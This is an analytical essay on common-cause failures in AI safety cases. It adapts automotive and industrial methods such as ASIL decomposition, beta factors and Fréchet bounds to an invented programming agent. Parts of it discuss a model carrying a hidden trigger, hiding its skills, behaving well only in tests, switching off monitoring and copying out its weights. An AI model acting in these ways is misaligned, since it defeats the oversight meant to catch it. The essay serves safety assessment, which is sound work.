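Favaro and Piovesan work through a decomposition for a controller that reads several sensors and starts a motor when they show the right combination. Starting the motor at the wrong moment is a level D hazard. Any one sensor could cause this by itself, so each inherits level D, and so does the software.

The hazard analysis then shows that an unwanted start is dangerous only above a certain speed. The engineers add a speed sensor and a check that blocks the motor above that speed. A dangerous start now requires two failures, but the engineers cannot lower any level until they show that the controller and the check are independent.

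They first consider running both on the same processor, with the application at QM and the check at D. In the analysis, they find that the two would share an operating system, firmware, memory and the arithmetic unit. A single fault in any of these could start the motor and disable the check. The engineers decide that a software split has too many problems and move the check to a separate chip, which cuts off the motor's driver circuit above the set speed. The chip has its own clock and power supply, runs no operating system and costs about a tenth as much as a full processor. Because the chip now carries the level D requirement, the main processor can drop to QM.

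Favaro and Piovesan also consider the other two splits. B + B would require two equivalent processors with differently designed software, which they call prohibitively expensive. C + A, with the processor at level C, would suit a project that has to reuse a simple chip from an earlier design. The targets for random hardware failures stay at level D in all of these splits.

Putting the two elements on separate chips doesn't protect against a mistake in the hazard analysis. If the analysis missed that the motor is also dangerous at low speed, someone can get hurt even when both elements work as intended.

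### Three sensors without a discount

Decomposition is harder to justify when the elements are never completely reliable. Werling and colleagues describe the safety work behind BMW's Personal Pilot L3, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h without the driver having to watch the road. In their simplified version of the design, the car has a radar, a camera and a lidar (laser scanner), and makes an emergency stop if at least two of them detect an obstacle.

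They illustrate the benefit with 1,000 encounters with pedestrians, in which the first sensor misses no one, the second misses one pedestrian and the third misses two. This gives estimated failure probabilities of about 0.1%, 0.2% and 0.3%. If the sensors fail independently, at least two of them miss the same pedestrian in about 1.1 of every 100,000 encounters. Engineers who tested the car only as a whole would need about 100,000 encounters without a failure to reach the same estimate. But if the third sensor misses every pedestrian that the second one misses, the probability that at least two sensors miss the same pedestrian is about 0.2%, roughly 180 times higher.

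Such overlaps have known causes. Radar and lidar software can both have trouble telling a stationary object from the background. Rain shortens the distance at which sensors detect an obstacle and makes the road slippery, so late detection tends to coincide with a long braking distance. In the paper's example, engineers train the software for the three sensors on separate datasets and check the shared training tools for errors. They also vary several suspected factors at once on a test track, because some have an effect only in combination. They keep a factor in the risk model if it affects more than one sensor, even if its effect on each is weak.

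Despite this work, the three sensors do not qualify for lower levels under ISO 26262. Each would have to meet the original requirement by itself, and none can, because every sensor sometimes misses an object. Werling and colleagues consider this a limitation of the standard. They keep each sensor channel at its original level and estimate the joint risk separately, from measured error rates and simulations that include the dependence.

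### The beta factor

IEC 61508 offers a simpler way to put a number on common causes. The beta factor, β, is the share of a component's failures that engineers assume to have a common cause and therefore to affect all the redundant copies at once. It is widely used in the nuclear, railway and process industries. For two identical channels that each fail with probability p,

P(both fail) = βp + [(1 − β)p]².

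The first term covers common causes, and the second covers separate failures that happen to coincide. If p is 0.1% and β is 5%, the probability that both fail is about 0.0051%, which is 51 times the value under independence. However reliable the channels are, a second channel reduces the probability of failure by at most a factor of 1/β, which is 20 here. When p is small, β nearly equals the correlation ρ between the two failures.

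Engineers usually set β with a checklist. *A Proposal for Enhancing IEC 61508 Methodology for the β-Factor Estimation* (Govardhan Rao, Castellanos-Ardila and Punnekkat) describes the one in IEC 61508, which has 37 questions about eight kinds of defence. The total score determines β, which is normally between 0.5% and 5% for logic units and between 1% and 10% for sensors and valves. There are other methods, such as Humphreys', which SINTEF's *Common cause failures in safety instrumented systems* covers alongside the one in IEC 61508.

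*Scoring Criteria for BETAPLUS Common Cause Model*, an appendix to the handbook *Reliability, Maintainability and Risk*, gives examples of such scores. In the first of its two columns, channels on separate circuit boards score up to 85 points, channels in separate racks up to 90, and channels in separate rooms or buildings up to 95. An electronic channel paired with a mechanical or pneumatic one scores up to 100.

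β is arguably a convention, because the scores reflect expert judgement and generic assumptions, and the questions date from an earlier generation of technology. A plant with an unusual common cause that no question covers gets the same β as a plant without it. Still, a conventional 5% is probably closer to the truth than the zero that engineers implicitly assume when they multiply failure probabilities. An operator with many similar valves can also compare the assumed β with maintenance records. No such records exist for safety arguments about AI models, so an AI developer who adopted 5% would have no comparable experience to support it.

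### Possible common causes for the three AI legs

The checklist is easier to borrow. For each possible common cause in the invented programming agent example, the table lists the error it could produce in each leg and a measure against it.

| Possible common cause | Inability leg | Safeguard leg | Propensity leg | Measure or evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One set of weights | A hidden trigger unlocks a skill that the tests missed | The trigger sets off behaviour that the monitoring has never met | Good behaviour ends when the trigger appears | Protections that work without the model, such as network isolation, and expert attacks on them |
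| Shared training data | Published descriptions help the model recognise skill tests | A monitor trained on similar data overlooks the same tricks | The model has learned which answers testers want | A search of the training data for test material, and a monitor trained on other data |
| Weak capability elicitation | Testers underestimate the model's skill | The red team attacks less skilfully than the model could | The model makes no attempt because it can't yet see how | Training on worked solutions, and a second team that tries to get better results |
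| Evaluation awareness | The model hides its skill | The model behaves unusually well while staff tune the monitoring | The model behaves well only in tests | More realistic tests, and comparison with real use |
| Same test environment | A fault makes an easy task impossible | The logs omit events that the monitoring should detect | The model never gets a real opportunity | A second environment, and planted cases with known results |
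| One team writing and judging every leg | The team tests the wrong skills | The team guards the wrong routes | The team tests the wrong temptations | Different authors, and outside reviewers who choose their own tests |
| Rising capability | New skills make old results obsolete | The model outgrows the protections | The model hides its aims better | Repeat tests whenever capability rises by a set amount |

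The procedure for cars can be applied to the row about the test environment. Suppose the developer runs the capability and propensity tests on the same simulated server, and a wrong setting blocks all outgoing connections. The model then fails to copy its weights out in the capability tests, and no copies leave the server in the propensity tests, so both results look reassuring. Monitoring tuned on the server's logs would also never have processed a successful outgoing connection, so the wrong setting would affect all three legs.

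The fault is plausible, since a wrong setting caused the opposite problem in Anthropic's cybersecurity tests by connecting the models to the internet. An easy check would be a short script that tries to send a harmless file out of the simulation by a route that should work. If the script fails, the developer discards the results. The safety case would then cite a record of the script succeeding before each round of tests. This check would catch a blocked connection but not, for example, a simulation that looks obviously artificial.

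Failures can also cascade between the legs of an AI safety case. If the model is more capable than the developer thinks, it might switch off the monitoring, so an error in the inability leg would make the safeguard leg fail too. Running the monitor on a machine the model cannot reach would make it much harder to switch off. But if the monitor is a copy of the same model, their shared weights are still a common cause of failure.

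Separate teams and test environments mostly cost money. They do not remove evaluation awareness or the single set of weights.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* has a more general checklist of what two AI systems might share when one checks the other's work. It covers training data, model ancestry, training procedure and vendor, tools and prompts, the method of checking, and the standard they check against. Part of the paper criticises IEEE 1012, a standard for verifying systems and software under which a checker is independent if it is technically, managerially and financially separate from the developer. Two companies can meet all three conditions and still build on the same base model. The paper proposes tests for shared origins, such as planting harmless markers in public data to find out which models have learned from it. It also notes that, for the types of fault they cover, conventional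 program analysers and mathematical proofs do not share a trained model's blind spots. Its central claim, that AI systems which write, defend and attack software will fail together if they have the same origins, is still a hypothesis.

### Which alignment techniques share weaknesses?

*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, by Leonard Dung and Florian Mai, applies a similar idea to the training methods behind a propensity leg. They chose seven techniques and seven conditions under which a technique might fail, then used the literature and their own reasoning to judge which conditions threaten which techniques.

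In learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and training rewards the ones they prefer. AI feedback replaces most of the raters with a model that follows written principles. In weak-to-strong training, a weaker supervisor trains a more capable model. Scientist AI is a proposed system that explains and predicts without pursuing goals. In iterated amplification, a person breaks tasks into simpler parts.

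| Technique | High cost | Extreme or sudden capability | Early deception | Collusion | Emergent misalignment | Hard evaluation | Bad generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI feedback | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Weak-to-strong training | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Debate | Unclear | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
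| Representation engineering | No | No | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Scientist AI | Yes | Unclear | No | Unclear | No | No | No |
| Iterated amplification | Yes | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |

"Yes" means the condition threatens the technique. Emergent misalignment is the finding that training a model on a narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, can make it misbehave in unrelated areas. Evaluation is hard if judging an answer is about as difficult as producing it.

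Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong training fit most easily into current training, but they have almost the same weaknesses. All five conditions that threaten human feedback also threaten the other two, so a developer who combines the three gains little protection against those conditions. Debate and representation engineering share only one weakness, bad generalisation, but it threatens every technique except Scientist AI. Scientist AI and representation engineering have no definite weakness in common, but Dung and Mai say substantial research is needed to find out whether Scientist AI can be combined with today's training methods.

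The table's entries are debatable. For example, it lists iterated amplification as unaffected by deception and collusion, but Dung and Mai write in the text that both might affect it. Counting shared weaknesses also doesn't measure correlation, since one likely condition can matter more than five unlikely ones. Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory and leave out monitoring and safety evaluations. The table is most useful as a list of questions for a developer who claims that several training methods back each other up.

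### How far the comparison with cars holds

A car engineer can move a safety check to another chip, but an AI developer can't separate the inability and propensity arguments this way because both describe the same model. Part of the safeguard argument can be separate, however. For example, a network block doesn't run on the model's weights, so it may still work regardless of the model's propensities.

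The motor example carries over fairly well to the programming agent. ISO 26262 generally assumes that a system is safe once someone switches off the faulty function. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* points out that this isn't true of a self-driving car, which has to keep driving. But the developer can usually stop a programming agent without causing harm. It could follow the D + QM split and put the full burden of proof on a simple, separate block on outgoing connections, without relying on claims about the model's skills or intentions. The block would still have to withstand a very capable attacker, whereas the chip in the car only has to deal with malfunctions in a controller that isn't looking for a way around it.

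The other splits fit less well. BMW's sensors didn't qualify because none could meet the requirement alone, and neither can the legs in the invented example. If the acceptable probability of a catastrophe is 0.1%, legs with doubts of 5%, 10% and 20% all fall far short. The developer might reply, like BMW, that the rule is too strict for imperfect elements. But the developer has only three opinions about one model, so it can't measure how often they are wrong together, as BMW's engineers can with sensor failures.

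AI developers also have no integrity levels to work with. When carmakers split a level D requirement into two level B requirements, the standard specifies what work each level involves. Nobody has agreed what level B work on a propensity leg would be. Even ISO/PAS 8800, the newer guidance on AI in cars, does not vary its methods by integrity level, as Werling and colleagues note.

AI developers also couldn't take a precise threshold for "sufficient" independence from car safety standards, because car engineers themselves have to rely on judgement. Two engineers could reasonably disagree about whether teams with the same training and tools are independent enough.

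### Borrowing the procedure without the discount

Some of these problems disappear if developers search for common causes as carmakers do, but don't relax their requirements in return. They would list the possible causes, add measures against them, collect evidence and have someone else check the work. They would not accept weaker evidence for one leg because a second exists, just as two car elements keep their original level of strictness when engineers can't show that they are independent. To claim that the joint doubt is lower than the doubt in the best single leg, developers would need a separate justification, such as a calculation that includes the common causes they found.

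Delegation Risk Framework's *ASIL Decomposition (Automotive)*, a web page that applies the method to AI, shows the risk of claiming the discount. It multiplies two failure probabilities of one in ten thousand to get one in a hundred million, and treats two level B components as roughly equivalent to one level D component. The page states that this works only if the components fail independently, and recommends different algorithms, teams and processors. But with a β of 5%, the joint probability would be about one in two hundred thousand, or 500 times higher.

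Feakins and colleagues object that AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" without enough of the practice, which is also a reason to borrow the procedure. In the same paper, they warn against turning safety arguments into rigid standards. That is a reason not to invent an AI version of the β checklist with fixed scores, because a developer could fill it in without thinking about the model in question.

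Carmakers have a financial reason to do this analysis well, because successfully splitting a safety requirement between independent components makes the product cheaper. Without a similar saving, an AI developer would mainly find reasons to doubt its own safety case, and might be tempted to stop looking early. Reviewers could counter this by refusing to count several arguments as supporting each other until the developer has shown them its search for common causes.

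## Worst-case bounds when the dependence is unknown

A careful search for common causes may miss some, and it seldom shows how often two legs would be wrong together. A reviewer who knows only the doubt about each leg can still calculate the highest and lowest joint doubt consistent with those figures. George Boole knew of such limits in 1854. In 1935 Maurice Fréchet proved that no tighter limits are possible without information about the dependence, and they are now called the Fréchet bounds.

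### Deriving the bounds

Let p and q be the doubts about two legs. Both legs can be wrong only when the first is wrong, so the joint doubt can't be higher than p. For the same reason, it can't be higher than q.

The lower limit follows from the probability that at least one leg is wrong. This equals p + q minus the joint doubt, because adding p and q counts the cases where both are wrong twice. Since no probability exceeds 1, the joint doubt must be at least p + q − 1. It can't be negative either, so

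max(0, p + q − 1) ≤ joint doubt ≤ min(p, q).

*Dependence in probabilistic modeling, Dempster-Shafer theory, and probability bounds analysis* (Ferson, Nelsen and colleagues, 2004) illustrates the bounds with two shapes in a square of area 1. The area of each shape is the probability of an event, and the area of their overlap is the probability that both events happen. We can move the shapes or change their outlines, but not their areas. The overlap is largest when the smaller shape lies entirely inside the larger one. It is smallest when the shapes are as far apart as the square allows, so areas of 0.6 and 0.7 must overlap by at least 0.3. Both extremes are possible, so narrower bounds would be wrong for some kinds of dependence.

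With three or more alternative legs, the probability that the case fails is at most the smallest doubt, and its lower limit is zero unless the doubts are very large. If all the legs are required, the probability is at least the largest doubt and at most the sum of the doubts. The invented example, with doubts of 10%, 5% and 20%, has the following limits.

| Arrangement | Lowest doubt | Doubt if independent | Highest doubt |
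|---|---|---|---|
| Alternative legs (the case fails if all three are wrong) | 0% | 0.1% | 5% |
| Required legs (the case fails if any one is wrong) | 20% | 31.6% | 35% |

The 31.6% is 1 − 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.80. The lowest figure for required legs, 20%, applies if the inability and safeguard legs are wrong only when the propensity leg is wrong too.

Not knowing the dependence matters much more for alternative legs than for required ones. A reviewer who assumes independence could understate the doubt by a factor of fifty for alternative legs, but by only 3.4 percentage points for required legs. For required legs, the reviewer can add the doubts and lose little by being cautious.

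*R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a method for deciding whether to authorise the use of an AI system, uses the Fréchet bounds by default for safety controls. If two controls fail with probabilities of 10% and 20%, the developer may claim a 2% probability that both fail only after demonstrating that the failures are independent. Otherwise the developer may claim only that the probability is between 0 and 10%. Nobody has yet tested whether the method leads to better decisions.

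### Bounding a shared doubt about assumptions

The same limits apply to the assumptions behind two legs. In Bloomfield and Littlewood's example of two statistical legs, each with 10% doubt about its assumptions and 10% about its evidence, let r be the probability that both sets of assumptions are false. If we cautiously treat the claim as false in that case, the doubt with both legs is

0.10 × (1 − r) + r.

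The Fréchet bounds restrict r to between 0 and 10%, and so restrict confidence to between 81% and 90%.

| Chance that both sets of assumptions are false | Confidence with two legs |
|---|---|
| 0% | 90% |
| 0.5% | 89.55% |
| 1% (the value under independence) | 89.1% |
| 5% | 85.5% |
| 10% | 81%, the same as one leg |

Compared with independence, negative dependence would improve the result here by at most 0.9 percentage points, while complete dependence would worsen it by 8.1 points. A developer in this position therefore has little reason to look for argument legs with opposite weaknesses, but good reason to avoid strong positive dependence.

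Two legs with independent assumptions would give 97.2% confidence in the claim if the claim were certain whenever both legs were valid, rather than no more likely than with one valid leg. Bloomfield and Littlewood consider this perhaps unrealistically optimistic.

They also combine a testing leg with a proof leg, where the proof gives certainty if its assumptions are true. With a 10% chance that each leg's assumptions are false, the proof alone gives 90% confidence and the tests alone give 81%. Together they give 98.1% if the assumptions are independent. By the same formula, confidence falls to 94.5% if there is a 5% chance that both legs' assumptions are false. In the worst case, where they are always false together, confidence is 90%, the same as with the proof alone.

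### Adding up the doubts in a cyber safety case

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* contains a calculation for required claims, using a fragment of the cyber inability template. The fragment's main claim is that the developer would detect a new kind of AI-enabled attack and take the model offline within seven days. Three smaller claims support it: monitoring detects the attack within one day, staff update the safety case within five days, and they take the model offline within one more day. Confidence in each smaller claim has two components, one for the claim given its evidence and one for the soundness of that evidence. A seventh component is confidence that the three steps together are enough.

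The paper compares two ways to combine the components. The product method multiplies the seven confidences, and the sum-of-doubts method adds the seven doubts. With illustrative confidences between 60% and 90%, the product is about 17%. The doubts add up to 150%, so the second method gives a lower bound of zero on overall confidence.

For 95% confidence in the main claim, each component would need 99.27% confidence by the product method and 99.29% by the sum of doubts. The paper calls this extremely difficult to achieve, and the fragment is only a small part of a full safety case.

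The two methods agree closely because independent doubts of less than 1% rarely coincide, so the sum counts hardly any case twice. The paper presents both methods as relying on independence, but the sum of doubts is the Fréchet upper limit on the total doubt when every claim is required, and it holds for any dependence. The sum equals the total doubt if no two components are ever wrong together, and otherwise overstates it.

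At the other extreme, if the components were always wrong together, 95% confidence in each would be enough. The requirement is therefore between 95% and 99.3%, and probably below the top of that range because of the shared staff and budget the paper mentions. Both methods treat every component as required, so neither accounts for alternative legs. The paper leaves open whether a case with several different arguments for one claim could do better.

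### How partial knowledge narrows the bounds

A reviewer usually knows something about how the legs are related. Ferson and colleagues suggest starting with the direction of the dependence. Components with the same manufacturer and repair history, for example, probably fail together at least as often as independent ones would. If the dependence between two legs is not negative, the lower limit on their joint doubt rises from zero to pq. For the inability and safeguard legs, this puts the joint doubt between 0.5% and 5%.

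If learning that some legs are wrong never makes another less doubtful, the probability that all three are wrong is between 0.1% and 5%. This condition rules out results better than independence but leaves the worst case unchanged. When the case needs every leg, ruling out negative dependence lowers the highest possible doubt from 35% to 31.6%, so independence becomes the worst case.

*Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) reports an example in which an agent fails a task if it gets any step wrong. Errors tended to fall on the same difficult tasks, which tightened the bound on the probability of failure by 15%.

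Knowing that one leg is independent of the other two helps much more than knowing the direction of the dependence. Suppose the safeguard leg relies on a network block that works the same way whatever the model's skills and intentions. The probability that the inability and propensity legs are both wrong is at most 10%, and the safeguard leg is wrong with a probability of at most 5%, so the probability that all three are wrong is at most 0.05 × 0.10, or 0.5%. The reviewer doesn't need to know how the other two legs are related.

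Splitting a doubt by cause also helps tighten the bound. Suppose that two of the five percentage points of doubt about the safeguard leg come from the chance that a technician set up the isolation incorrectly, a mistake unrelated to the model. Those two points contribute at most 0.02 × 0.10, or 0.2%, to the joint doubt. The other three points could still coincide entirely with errors in the other legs, so the joint doubt is at most 3.2%.

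The table shows how each piece of knowledge changes the joint doubt when the three legs are alternatives. The last two rows are for a reviewer who knows the dependence completely.

| What the reviewer knows | Lowest joint doubt | Highest joint doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Only the three doubts | 0% | 5% |
| The dependence is not negative | 0.1% | 5% |
| Two points of the safeguard doubt are unrelated to the model | 0% | 3.2% |
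| The safeguard leg is independent of the other two | 0% | 0.5% |
| A 2% common cause defeats every leg, and the legs are otherwise independent | 2.045% | 2.045% |
| All three legs are independent | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Figures for how often pairs fail together also help, but they must be used carefully. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) gives an invented example of a caregiver robot that needs three layers to work, with probabilities of 95%, 90% and 92%. From these figures alone, the probability that all three work is at least 77%. If each pair of layers fails together 2% of the time, the paper's bound rises to 83%, but this is the highest possible value, because the calculation leaves out the probability that all three layers fail together. The guaranteed minimum is 81%. With the paper's own figure of 0.4% for a triple failure, the probability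 is 82.6%.

### A common cause sets a floor

The 2% common cause in the table could be a hidden trigger in the model's weights that would make all three legs wrong. If it is present, the case fails. If it isn't, the legs can still be wrong for separate reasons. To keep the total doubts at 10%, 5% and 20%, the doubts in the absence of the trigger have to be about 8.2%, 3.1% and 18.4%. The joint doubt is then

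0.02 + 0.98 × 0.082 × 0.031 × 0.184 ≈ 2.045%.

If the original doubts left out the trigger and the reviewer adds it, the result is 2.10%. In both cases, nearly all the joint doubt comes from the trigger.

Eslamimehr (2026), in *SAGE*, a proposed set of safeguards for generative AI, proves a general limit for detectors of dangerous requests. If a common cause with probability γ could disable all the detectors, adding more detectors cannot guarantee a joint failure probability below γ. To guarantee a lower probability, the developer has to make the common cause less likely. The beta factor in industrial safety leads to the same conclusion for identical machines.

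Adding a fourth leg with 10% doubt reduces the joint doubt from 2.045% to about 0.2% if that leg is independent of the other three, but only to about 2.004% if the trigger would defeat it as well.

A common cause can raise the joint doubt even if it only makes some legs more likely to be wrong. The reviewer in the earlier example saw a 5% chance that the model recognises tests, which led to a 4.6% chance that the inability and propensity legs are both wrong. If the safeguard leg has a 5% chance of being wrong, independently of the other two, the joint doubt for all three is about 0.23%. But if the developer tuned the monitoring on the model's behaviour in tests, the safeguard leg might be 50% likely to be wrong when the model recognises tests. The joint doubt is then about 1.8%, even though the overall doubt about the safeguard leg is still 5%.

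### When a reviewer can't state the doubts precisely

A reviewer who is also uncertain about the individual doubts may prefer to give them as ranges, and Ferson and colleagues show how to calculate with such ranges. Suppose the doubt is 5–15% for the inability leg, 3–8% for the safeguard leg and 10–30% for the propensity leg. If the legs are alternatives and nothing is known about their dependence, the joint doubt is between 0% and 8%. If they are independent, it is between 0.015% and 0.36%. The upper bound without assuming independence is more than twenty times the upper bound with it, so the unknown dependence still matters more than the imprecision in the individual doubts.

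Ferson and colleagues warn that how a formula is written affects the result when its inputs are ranges. For two independent required legs, the total doubt can be written as p + q − pq or as 1 − (1 − p)(1 − q). With the ranges for the inability and safeguard legs, the second form gives 7.9–21.8%. Using the ends of the ranges in the first form gives 6.8–22.9%, which is too wide because p and q each appear twice and can take a different value each time.

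They also warn that "a correlation of 0.2" can mean different things. If two events have probabilities of 29% and 22%, their joint probability is 6.4% under independence. With a correlation of 0.2, the ordinary correlation formula gives 10.1%. The Frank model, another common model of dependence, gives 6.95% when its own coefficient is set to 0.2. A reviewer who receives a correlation needs to know which formula it belongs to.

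#### Conservative Bayesian inference

Another cautious approach started from the kind of reasoning engineers used for Sizewell B. The original requirement was that the computer-based protection system fail on no more than one demand in 10,000, but experts couldn't agree that the evidence supported this. Regulators eventually accepted one in 1,000. According to *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011), part of the discussion seemed to rest on the idea that reasonable confidence in one in 10,000 makes it safe to treat one in 1,000 as true.

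Suppose an expert will say only that a system's failure rate is below y with probability 1 − x. Many probability distributions for the failure rate fit that statement. In the worst of them, the rate is y with probability 1 − x, and with probability x the system fails on every demand. The probability of failure on the next demand is then x + y − xy. To support a claim that this probability is no more than one in 1,000, the expert would need 99.91% confidence that the failure rate is below one in 10,000.

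Bishop and colleagues consider this bound too conservative to be useful on its own, but a few successful tests lower it substantially. Suppose the expert is 99% confident that the failure rate is below 0.05%. The worst-case probability of failure on the next demand is 1.05% before any tests, 0.30% after one success and 0.057% after fifty. One success rules out a system that fails every time, so the worst remaining possibility is much less severe.

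The figure never falls below 0.05%, no matter how many tests the system passes, because the expert has said nothing about lower rates. If the expert also gives a 10% chance that the system has no faults, passing a thousand tests reduces the figure to 0.042%.

This approach is now called conservative Bayesian inference. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, extend it to experts who give probabilities for several ranges of failure rates, and to tests with some failures. They emphasise that a set of beliefs is conservative only for a particular claim, statistical model and body of evidence. An assessor must therefore find the worst case again after new tests or for a different claim. Most of these calculations assume that the results of separate demands are independent, and Salako and Muhammad cite work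 in which small departures from that assumption had a significant effect.

The Fréchet upper limit follows the same principle because it is the worst joint doubt compatible with what the reviewer has said about each leg. But good test results help less with AI. Fifty successes are strong evidence about a protection system because a very unreliable one would almost certainly have failed at least once. A model that misbehaves only when a rare opportunity arises could pass every test. If the reviewer can't rule out that all of the 5% worst-case joint doubt concerns such models, that doubt stays at 5% after any number of good results. If the reviewer is willing to say that a dangerous model would pass at most half the time and a safe one would always pass, a pass lowers the joint doubt to at most 2.6%.

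### How much dependence a target allows

Instead of estimating the dependence, a reviewer can calculate how much of it would be too much. Suppose the target is a joint doubt of at most 1%, and the two legs have doubts of 5% and 10%. The joint doubt is the doubt about the first leg multiplied by the probability that the second is wrong when the first is. The highest acceptable value of that probability is therefore

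0.01 / 0.05 = 20%.

The corresponding correlation is (0.01 − 0.005) / 0.0654, or about 0.08. The second leg is wrong 10% of the time overall, so learning that the first leg is wrong may raise the probability that the second is wrong to at most 20%.

| Target for the joint doubt | How often the 10% leg may be wrong when the 5% leg is | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 60% | 0.38 |
| 2% | 40% | 0.23 |
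| 1% | 20% | 0.08 |
| 0.5% | 10% | 0 |

This lets the reviewer ask a more concrete question than "how dependent are the legs?" If the developer learned that isolation and monitoring don't work as claimed, would the chance that the model has the skills to copy its weights be greater than one in five? The answer is clearly yes if half of the doubt about the safeguard leg comes from the possibility that the model is much more skilled than the tests suggested, but it may be no if most of the doubt comes from possible ordinary mistakes in setting up the server.

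The same test can start from the inability leg. If the doubt about that leg is 10%, meeting the 1% target requires the safeguard leg to be wrong in at most 10% of the cases where the inability leg is wrong. In the earlier example, the original safeguard leg was wrong in 30% of those cases, far above the limit. The redesigned leg was independent of the inability leg but still narrowly missed the limit, at 12%.

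A third leg allows more dependence. If the joint doubt can be at most 1%, the inability and propensity legs may both be wrong in up to 20% of the cases where the safeguard leg is wrong, compared with 2% if all three are independent. But for the 0.1% that Clymer and colleagues mention as an acceptable risk, the limit is exactly 2%, the same as under independence, so the developer would have no room for positive dependence and would need stronger legs or an additional one.

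### Do worst-case bounds make extra legs worthless?

A developer could object that these bounds give no credit for extra work. For alternative legs, the worst case is the doubt about the best leg, so adding legs with more doubt doesn't change it. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) makes a similar complaint about chains of AI agents that must all succeed, calling the worst-case figure "right and useless". If each of four agents succeeds 75% of the time, the guaranteed probability that all four succeed is zero.

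The objection is correct if the reviewer knows only the three doubts. The safeguard leg may be wrong only when the other two are also wrong, in which case the extra legs add nothing. But further evidence about the dependence can change this. In the invented example, showing that the safeguard leg is independent of the other two lowers the highest possible joint doubt from 5% to 0.5%, so the inability and propensity legs then strengthen the case.

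However, the bound is a poor guide to where the developer should spend effort, because the best improvement depends on the kind of dependence, as the joint doubts in this table show.

| Improvement | Joint doubt if the legs are independent | Joint doubt with a 2% common cause | Worst-case joint doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 2.0% | 5% |
| Halve the propensity doubt to 10% | 0.05% | 2.0% | 5% |
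| Halve the safeguard doubt to 2.5% | 0.05% | 2.0% | 2.5% |
| Halve the common cause to 1% | Not applicable | 1.1% | 5% |

A developer who considered only the worst case would devote all its effort to the safeguard leg. That effort would be wasted if a common cause accounts for most of the joint doubt.

When people can observe failures repeatedly, they can use the data to narrow the bounds without assuming independence. Bhardwaj and colleagues record which agents in a four-stage chain succeed on the same tasks. Their method considers every probability distribution over the sixteen possible patterns of success and failure that fits the data, allowing for sampling error, and reports the lowest probability that all four agents succeed. With data on single agents and pairs, this lower bound is 24.6%. Adding data on groups of three raises it to 41.2%.

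Bhardwaj and colleagues advise against assuming a standard statistical model of dependence when the actual dependence is unknown. In one example, three agents each succeed 60% of the time, and each pair succeeds together 46.5% of the time. The probability that all three succeed could be anywhere from 33.0% to 46.5%, but a common model gives 39.2%. If the true probability is 33.0%, collecting more data of the same kind only makes the developer more certain of the wrong figure.

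The developer might also defend extra legs as insurance, since the others would remain if an incident refuted one. This works only if the legs are not too closely related. In the worst case for the invented example, an incident that refuted the safeguard leg would mean the inability and propensity legs were wrong too. If the safeguard leg were independent of the other two, the doubts about those two would stay at 10% and 20% after the incident, and the joint doubt would be at most 10%.

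## What test data can show about joint failure

Bhardwaj and colleagues narrowed the bounds for their chain of agents by counting failures. This method works well when failures are common. But good safeguards seldom fail, and they fail together even less often, so a developer may need a very large number of tests to learn anything about joint failure.

### How much a clean record proves

Suppose a safeguard misses a share p of all attempts to misuse a model. If the attempts are independent of each other, the probability that it stops all of n attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on p is the miss rate at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

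(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n.

After 1,000 attempts without a miss, the developer can rule out, with 95% confidence, miss rates above about 0.3%. For 99% confidence, the limit after n such attempts is about 4.6/n, which is the source of the 4,603 failure-free demands in Bloomfield and Littlewood's example.

Suppose the developer has a filter that checks prompts and a monitor that checks answers, and each misses 1% of attempts. If their misses are independent, both miss the same attempt once in 10,000. To confirm that the joint rate is no higher, the developer needs about 30,000 attempts with no joint misses. But if the true rate is exactly one in 10,000, 30,000 attempts will produce three joint misses on average, and the chance of seeing none is only 5%. A more realistic result would be six joint misses in 60,000 attempts, which puts the upper limit on the joint rate at about two in 10,000.

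Smaller tests reveal little because only attempts that get past the filter can become joint misses, and only about ten in 1,000 do. Even if the monitor stops all ten, its miss rate on such attempts could still be as high as 26%, since a monitor with that miss rate would stop all ten about 5% of the time (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05). The table gives the 95% upper limits when the developer sees no joint miss.

| Attempts | Attempts that get past the filter | Upper limit on the monitor's miss rate for those | Upper limit on the joint miss rate |
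|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 26% | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 30 | 9.5% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 3% | 0.03% |
| 30,000 | 300 | 1% | 0.01% |

If the monitor stops all ten test attempts that get past the filter, that is only weak evidence that the two complement each other. A monitor that missed 10% of such attempts, ten times as many as independence predicts, would still have a 35% chance of stopping all ten. The correlation between the filter's misses and the monitor's would then be only about 0.09.

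The developer could save some work by running the monitor only on attempts that have already got past the filter, but it would still need about 300 different attempts. Rewording ten attempts thirty times each would not be enough, because a monitor that recognises one version of an attempt will probably recognise the others.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* proposes a related measurement for a model that writes code and another that checks it. The developer divides the checker's miss rate on the writer's own flaws by its miss rate on flaws that someone else planted. If the checker misses 20% of the writer's flaws and 5% of the planted ones, the ratio is 4. If the two models' failures were independent, it would be 1. Planted flaws make rarity less of a problem, but the ratio is misleading if they are easier to find than natural ones.

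### Limits from life-critical software

The problem becomes much harder when the target is very strict. Butler and Finelli's 1993 paper *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* considers a system that is allowed a one-in-a-billion probability of failure during a ten-hour mission. A system that just meets this target runs for about ten billion hours on average before it fails. With ten copies tested at once, the first failure would take about 114,000 years on average to appear, and with 10,000 copies it would take about 114 years.

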